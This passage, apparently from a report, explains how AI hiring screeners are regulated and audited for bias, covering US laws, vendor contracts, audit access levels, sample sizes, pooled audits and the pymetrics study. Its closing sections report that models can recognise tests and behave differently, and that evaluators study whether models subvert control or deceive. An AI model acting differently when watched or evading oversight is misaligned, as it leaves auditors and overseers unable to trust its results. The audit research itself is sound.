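### New York City, California and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, puts its main duty on the employer. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

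The city's rules cover only tools that replace or largely determine a human decision, for example because their output counts for more than any other criterion. An employer whose recruiters treat the ranking as one factor among several may conclude that it is exempt. Raman and colleagues criticise this exemption because research shows that human oversight often fails to prevent bias. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

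California's rules on automated decision systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover vendors more clearly than federal law does, because their definition of an employer's agent includes anyone who performs a traditional hiring function for the employer, even through software. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that such agents can be directly liable under the state's discrimination law. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years.

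California doesn't require bias tests, but a court can consider whether a company tested its tool, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. This gives companies a reason not to follow Workday in keeping their tests privileged, since they would have to disclose the tests to use them in their own defence. Separate privacy rules will apply from 1 January 2027 to larger businesses that let software make hiring decisions with little human involvement. These businesses will have to notify applicants and, in some cases, let them opt out.

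In 2024, Colorado passed a law that would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. Before it took effect, the legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops both requirements. It focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review, and it requires developers to give deployers information about their tools.

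The laws therefore differ on who is responsible for a vendor's model. New York City makes the employer responsible for an audit of a tool it didn't build, California can hold both the employer and the vendor liable for discrimination, and Colorado now mainly requires them to inform people. An employer that recruits in all three places needs its vendor's cooperation to comply.

### What an operator can secure by contract

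A contract with the vendor can't remove the employer's liability to applicants. The vendor can promise to reimburse the employer for damages, but an applicant can still sue the employer, and a small vendor may be unable to pay. The employer can use the contract to obtain the information and access it needs to find a gap before an applicant does. Large customers will find this easier than small ones, which often have to accept standard terms. Article 25 allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for contracts between vendors and their suppliers, and a small vendor could use these to ask its provider for more.

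The employer should ask the vendor for test results that give the number of applicants and selections in each group, the test date, and the version of the model and prompt tested. A vendor's statement that it tests for bias is worth little, as Workday's fact sheet shows. The contract should require the vendor to run a test for business purposes and share the results, separate from any privileged test by its lawyers.

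The employer should also ask for its own results, not just an average across customers. Suppose ten employers of equal size use the screener. Nine of them select 30% of both groups, and the tenth selects 30% of group A and 21% of group B. The combined rates are 30% and 29.1%, an impact ratio of 0.97, which hides the tenth employer's ratio of 0.70.

The vendor should promise to announce any change of model, prompt or scoring method, and to let the employer run old applications through the new version first. The notice period can't be much longer than the one the vendor gets from its provider. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o, so a vendor that promises its customers six may be unable to keep that promise. The employer can instead ask for the right to suspend the tool or leave the contract without penalty if the new version widens the gap.

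**Data.** Workday's customers own their applicant data, but ownership doesn't help an employer that can't export the data in a usable form. The contract should let the employer export each applicant's score or rating, the final ranking, and the model version that produced them. It should also require the vendor to keep these records for as long as the law demands, which is four years in California. A European employer should match the scores to its records of applicants' demographic groups itself, because Article 4a forbids sharing sensitive data with other parties.

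Many software contracts prohibit customers from probing or reverse-engineering the product, and a vendor could invoke such a clause against an auditor who submits thousands of artificial CVs. The employer should get explicit permission for the audit, enough access to run the tests, and the right to give the results to regulators. The vendor may also need its own provider's permission, since the test CVs will pass through the provider's model and count against the vendor's usage limits.

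## What an outside audit can establish

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that a rigorous audit needs access to the model's internals and to the documents and data behind it, as well as the ability to test it from outside. Another view is that an auditor who can submit CVs to a screener and read the ratings needs no other access, because group fairness concerns outcomes and anyone can count outcomes from outside. Google took a similar position in 2021 while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. The paper calls this claim unsubstantiated.

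The disagreement is partly about what an audit is for. Counting can show that a gap exists, but not what causes it or whether it would appear among applicants unlike those tested.

### What each kind of access reveals

Black-box access allows only queries. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word. White-box access covers the weights and activations and allows fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. The employer's records of its own decisions are listed separately here because the provider and the vendor may both lack them.

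| Access | What the auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether ratings change with the name, and how selection rates differ on the CVs tested | The cause of a gap, and behaviour on very different CVs |
| Queries with scores | Also how well the scores rank people within each group | The same |
| Weights and activations | Whether the model represents race or sex internally, and whether removing that information changes its ratings | How employers use the ratings |
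| Documents, training data and internal tests | What the company chose, what it knew and where problems are likely | Whether the current model behaves as described |
| Records of real decisions | The impact ratio among actual applicants | Whether rejected applicants would have done well |

The most general objection to black-box testing is that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave on every input without further assumptions. This matters a great deal for rare failures, where a single bad output can do serious harm, but less for selection rates, which are averages. If the auditor draws applicants at random from the employer's own pool, ordinary statistics put a limit on how far the measured rates are likely to be from the true ones, whatever is inside the model. The auditor need only assume that future applicants will resemble past ones. But the objection is strong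 when the auditor tests invented CVs or wants to apply one employer's result to another.

An outside audit can also miss unfairness, because a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its reasoning. An auditor who can only query the system can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a gap between groups shrinks after an update, the auditor can't tell whether the provider improved the model or the vendor added a rule that covers up the problem. The auditor can't rely on the model's explanations either, because they often don't match how it reached the decision.

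Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of access to a model's internals with a chatbot that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. Without that access, an auditor can only collect examples in which the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers. An auditor who can see the activations can also train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to act on, which is stronger evidence against tailoring than any list of examples.

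An auditor could run the same test on the CV screener after deleting names, but the classifier would often succeed because languages and hobbies can reveal an applicant's ethnicity. Success would show that the activations contain information about ethnicity, but not that the screener uses it. To test that, the auditor could edit the information out of the activations, as Karvonen and Marks did, and see whether the ratings change. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

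Documents can save an auditor a lot of searching. If they show that a company trained its model on the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor knows which biases to test for first. Internal test results show which problems the company already knew about, which is one reason the plaintiffs in *Mobley* wanted Workday's results.

Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe several precautions, including an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the provider's servers so the weights never leave them, and on-site work under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had, because when an audit finds no problems, readers need to know whether the auditor had enough access to find them.

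### Paired tests

An auditor can run a paired test using only queries, and the test is unusually sensitive because it compares each CV with itself. Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 CVs twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B, and the decision changes for 40 of them. The screener selects only the group A version in 30 cases and only the group B version in the other 10. The gap is 20 in 1,000, or two percentage points. If names had no effect, the 40 changes should split about evenly. The observed split is 20 / √40 ≈ 3.2 standard errors from even, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the auditor had instead compared 1,000 different people in each group, with selection rates near 30%, a two-point gap would be only about one standard error.

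Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, tested three small open-weight models as librarians. They sent the models emails asking for help with research questions or with tasks such as uploading a CV, and signed them with names from 12 combinations of sex and race. The result depends on whether the names really signal those groups. They then trained classifiers to guess the sender's group from the reply. This method suits free text because the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance what kind of difference to look for. They found no compelling evidence of differences by race, and only a minor difference by sex, which appeared in one model and one setting and came from the greeting.

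The result on race is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose first names by sex alone, so only the surname indicated race, and they drew surnames according to how common they are in each group. This usually gives Hispanic and Asian senders a recognisable name, but the most common surnames among Black Americans, such as Williams and Johnson, are also common among white Americans. The audit might therefore have missed differences in how a model treats Black and white patrons. Wang and colleagues also point out that replies with similar wording can still differ in accuracy or depth.

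Economists have long run similar tests on employers by sending them invented applications and recording who gets a call back. The largest such study, by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. It found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that such studies can't isolate the effect of an algorithm, because they cover the whole first stage of hiring, including the recruiters.

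### Audits of real decisions

An audit of real decisions covers all the differences between the groups' applications, including education, languages and previous jobs. It produces the impact ratio, which a paired test can't. However, it doesn't separate the screener's bias from real differences in qualifications, and it leaves out anyone the job advert discouraged from applying.

A tool can pass either test and fail the other. It might mark down every CV with a group B name but still select both groups at the same rate, because group B's applicants are better qualified. An auditor who runs both tests can narrow down the cause. If the impact ratio is 0.70 and changing the names makes no difference, the next step is to change other parts of the CV, one at a time.

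### How many cases an audit needs

Auditors usually plan for a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, called the power of the test. For true selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Rates of 30% and 24%, which are exactly at the four-fifths threshold, give

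7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1824) / 0.0036 ≈ 855

so the auditor needs about 1,700 applicants altogether. The number changes quickly with the rates:

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 21% | 0.70 | about 360 |
| 30% and 24% | 0.80 | about 855 |
| 30% and 27% | 0.90 | about 3,550 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | about 6,730 |

Halving the gap between two groups' selection rates roughly quadruples the number of applicants an auditor needs to detect it. If the employer is very selective, the auditor needs far more applicants to detect the same impact ratio, because the gap in percentage points is so small. Unequal group sizes also raise the total. If a tenth of applicants belong to group B, the auditor needs about 450 from group B and 4,030 from group A, or 4,480 in all.

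An audit that finds no gap may have been too small to detect one. With 200 people in each group, an audit will miss the gap between 30% and 24% about 73% of the time. An employer that wants a clean result therefore has a reason to keep its audit small. A report should give the range of gaps that the data can't rule out as well as the verdict. If each group has 855 people and a rate of 27%, the true gap could still be up to about four points in either direction.

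### Using fewer queries

Some auditors have more cases than their budget or the provider's usage limits allow them to send to the model. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which cases to send in order to estimate the difference in AUC between two groups. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In hiring, each group's AUC would measure how well the screener tells good applicants from bad ones within that group.

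The method, called BAFA, starts with a small sample of queries. It trains two small language models to imitate the scores received so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two gaps. BAFA next queries the cases on which the two models disagree most, because those answers will do the most to rule one of them out. It repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

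The researchers compared it with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random in fixed proportions. The table gives the average number of queries before the error fell below a target.

| Audited model | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector, made biased on purpose | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detector, made biased on purpose | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
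| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The headline figure of 41 times fewer queries comes from the first row, but the researchers had built a gap of about 0.14 into that test. On the commercial model, BAFA needed about a fifth as many queries at the stricter target and about two thirds as many at the looser one. The real gap there was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate that could be off by 0.05 would be of little use.

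Hartmann and colleagues could tell when the error had fallen below the target because they knew the right answer. A real auditor would have to rely on the range between the two imitations, which is only as accurate as the imitations. BAFA also reduces the number of queries an audit needs, but not the amount of data. It selected from about 50,000 cases with known groups and outcomes, and it needs scores, which many hosted models no longer return. It suits an auditor who has to test a large dataset repeatedly, such as a regulator monitoring content moderation, but would be of little use to an employer with 50 known outcomes.

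### Pooling the results of several auditors

An employer with too few applicants could combine its results with those of others that use the same tool. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without sharing CVs. Each auditor queries the model with its own cases and passes on only four numbers: how many people it tested in each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision. Each auditor then adds up everyone's numbers and calculates the gap in selection rates from the totals.

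Small, separate audits can be very wrong. In one study, researchers divided a set of online comments among 20 auditors, and each auditor measured how differently an open-weight model flagged comments about two groups. The middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14 when the auditors received similar comments and 1.81, out of a possible 2, when they received very different ones.

Pooling carries the risk that a participant may secretly want the model to look fair. In one test where the true gap was −0.23, two dishonest auditors among 22 could make the model pass by inventing figures. Biswas and colleagues therefore give each auditor a fixed number of queries per round and check its figures against its own earlier ones. Honest auditors draw from the same cases every time, so their figures stay consistent. A dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out everyone else's, and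 the others then give it less weight.

This defence reduced the error by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no very unfair or moderately unfair model passed. Models close to the threshold were harder to judge because a small distortion can change the verdict. The researchers assume that dishonest auditors don't coordinate. An auditor that invented the same moderate figures in every round could also look consistent, although the fixed number of queries would limit the damage. This is a realistic concern in hiring because every employer in the pool would prefer its own tool to look fair.

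Adding up the counts across employers can produce a gap that no single employer has, so the pooled figure may not answer an employer's question. Suppose that one employer gets 900 applications from group A and 100 from group B, and selects 30% of each group. Another gets 100 from group A and 400 from group B, and selects 10% of each. Together they select 280 of 1,000 people from group A (28%) and 70 of 500 from group B (14%). This gap comes entirely from who applied where. The pooled figure is the right one if a single platform moderates everyone's comments, but these two employers are filling different jobs.

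### Four million applications at pymetrics

Pooling can also hide real gaps. The best evidence comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who studied 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor pymetrics had screened all the applications.

Pymetrics assessed applicants with 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. Its tools didn't read CVs and were not foundation models. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Applicants needed a score of at least 0.5 to be recommended, and on average 58.2% reached it. The company also aimed to remove bias from each model during training. In an earlier study that pymetrics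 funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that it trained them under a constraint against adverse impact.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and the company's own researchers had published a similar result. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position with enough applicants who had stated their race, and counted it as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

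| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

These counts are adjusted because some of several hundred tests will show a gap by chance. Without that adjustment, 136 positions, or 17.6%, had adverse impact on Black applicants. The problem was most common in technical and management jobs and much rarer in sales. Women faced adverse impact in 17 positions and men in one. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants in the affected positions as often as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

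Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so many positions had too little data to test, and the researchers expect their counts to be too low. They also didn't know who would have done the jobs well, or whether another procedure would have served the employers equally well with a smaller gap. The data can't show that these tools increase racial bias, because nobody knows how the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), nevertheless says that they do.

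The finding matters to the case for fairness-constrained training because pymetrics, which had full control of its models and tried to remove adverse impact from each one, still had it in a tenth of the positions tested. One possible reason is that a constraint holds for the people in the training data but not for those who apply later, as Woodworth and colleagues' theory would predict. The researchers couldn't confirm this because they couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models. The rates can't be applied to screeners built on language models, but pooling data across positions can hide adverse impact in those tools too. Bommasani and colleagues warn that New York City's guidance on its required audits appears to merge data from different positions and employers. A tool with the same pattern as pymetrics' could pass such an audit.

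### People whom every employer rejects

Because pymetrics gave each applicant a single ID, the researchers could also track people across employers. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, got no recommendation. That figure has attracted attention, but the result for four applications rests on a much larger group of more than 35,000 people.

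Some of the overlap in scores came from the system's design. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, and 42 models served more than one employer, so a second application could get exactly the same score as the first. More often, different models weighted the same game results in similar ways.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the 83,000 invented applications, where rejections by every employer were about as common as chance would predict. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may come from having one vendor screen everyone. But the comparison is imperfect, because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for all the employers to reject. Real applicants differ, and some whom every pymetrics model rejected may have been poor candidates for all of those jobs. The researchers acknowledge that they can't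 measure this.

The researchers could test whether people were rejected everywhere only because they had applied to the wrong jobs. They took a random sample of 1,000 applicants and asked pymetrics to run their stored results through 495 models, which worked for 939 of them. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the models used in that person's actual applications, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

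Nobody could run this simulation on human recruiters, and it would be harder with a hosted language model. The pymetrics models always gave the same score to the same results, and the company had kept the models. A hosted model may give different outputs for the same input, and its provider may not keep old versions.

The researchers got the data because pymetrics agreed to provide it. Under the contract, the company could review a manuscript for 30 days and remove confidential information, but it couldn't change or block the findings. If the findings were negative, it could begin fixing the problem and have the publication describe its efforts. The researchers couldn't pass the data on, so others can't check the analysis without their own agreement. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage other vendors from volunteering. They want legislators to consider requiring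 access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

### Checking that the model is still the same

After an audit, the vendor can rewrite its prompt, or the provider can change the model without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues cite such updates as a reason to repeat audits, but a full audit every month would be expensive. Checking first whether anything has changed is cheaper.

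To check whether the tool has changed since the audit, the auditor keeps a fixed set of CVs and runs them through it twice on the day of the audit to see how much the decisions vary by chance. Suppose the two runs give different decisions for 15 of 500 CVs, or 3%. Three months later, the auditor runs the same CVs again and finds that 40 decisions, or 8%, differ from the first run. The difference of five percentage points has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so random variation is a poor explanation. The auditor can do this check without outcome data or group labels.

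Comparing yes-or-no decisions from two dates can miss small changes, because a slight shift in every score moves few people across the cutoff. Scores are more sensitive, and so is written text, since two models that agree on a decision usually explain it in different words. The auditor can measure how similar the texts from the two dates are, then repeat the measurement many times with the date labels shuffled at random. If the real dates separate the texts better than nearly all of the shuffled ones, something has changed.

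A change means that the old audit no longer clearly applies. It doesn't show that the tool has become less fair, since even a switch to different hardware can alter some answers. The auditor can run a quick paired test before deciding whether to repeat the whole audit. An unchanged result covers only the CVs in the set and the account that submitted them. A provider could serve different versions to different customers, so the auditor should run the check through the employer's own account and the vendor's complete tool. For firmer evidence, a provider could have secure hardware certify which weights produced each answer, but this requires the provider's cooperation and wouldn't reveal a change in the vendor's prompt.

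### Audits that the system can recognise

All of these tests assume that the tool treats test cases like any others. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know what a black-box test contains can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. This can happen without bad faith, since a vendor that keeps revising its prompt until the tool does well on a published set of test CVs will probably improve its results more on those CVs than on real ones. Models can also detect that they are being tested, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists as one of three main limitations of testing a model just before its release.

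If a tool can recognise an audit, this mainly weakens the evidence from a pass. A tool that discriminates even in a test it could recognise is unlikely to do better outside the audit. In an audit with 855 people per group, a fair tool passes 95% of the time and a tool with rates of 30% and 24% passes 20% of the time, so a pass is almost five times as likely from the fair tool. But if half of all unfair tools behave like fair ones during an audit, an unfair tool passes about 58% of the time, and a pass is only 1.65 times as likely from a fair tool. A larger sample wouldn't help much, because the tools that behave differently during audits would still pass.

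An auditor can make an audit harder to detect by using real applications and sending them through the employer's account among its normal traffic. Biswas and colleagues similarly assume that a provider can't distinguish their auditors' queries from those of ordinary users. Paired tests are easier to detect, because two CVs that differ only in the name are unusual. Records of decisions made before anyone planned an audit are the safest evidence, because nobody could have adjusted those decisions to the test.

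### Embedded evaluators

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to their offices or systems, giving them much of the access that Casper and colleagues asked for. The announcements don't mention discrimination. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

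Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, and that one of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before publication. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control.

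Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests the company refused. But it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove other non-public information. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access.

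The same arrangements could also support a discrimination audit. An embedded evaluator could run paired tests on a model before its release, look for representations of race and sex in its activations, and check whether removing them changes how it rates CVs. Outsiders can't do the last two with a proprietary model today. The evaluator still couldn't calculate an employer's impact ratio, because the provider doesn't know who applied, which groups they belong to or where the employer set its cutoff.
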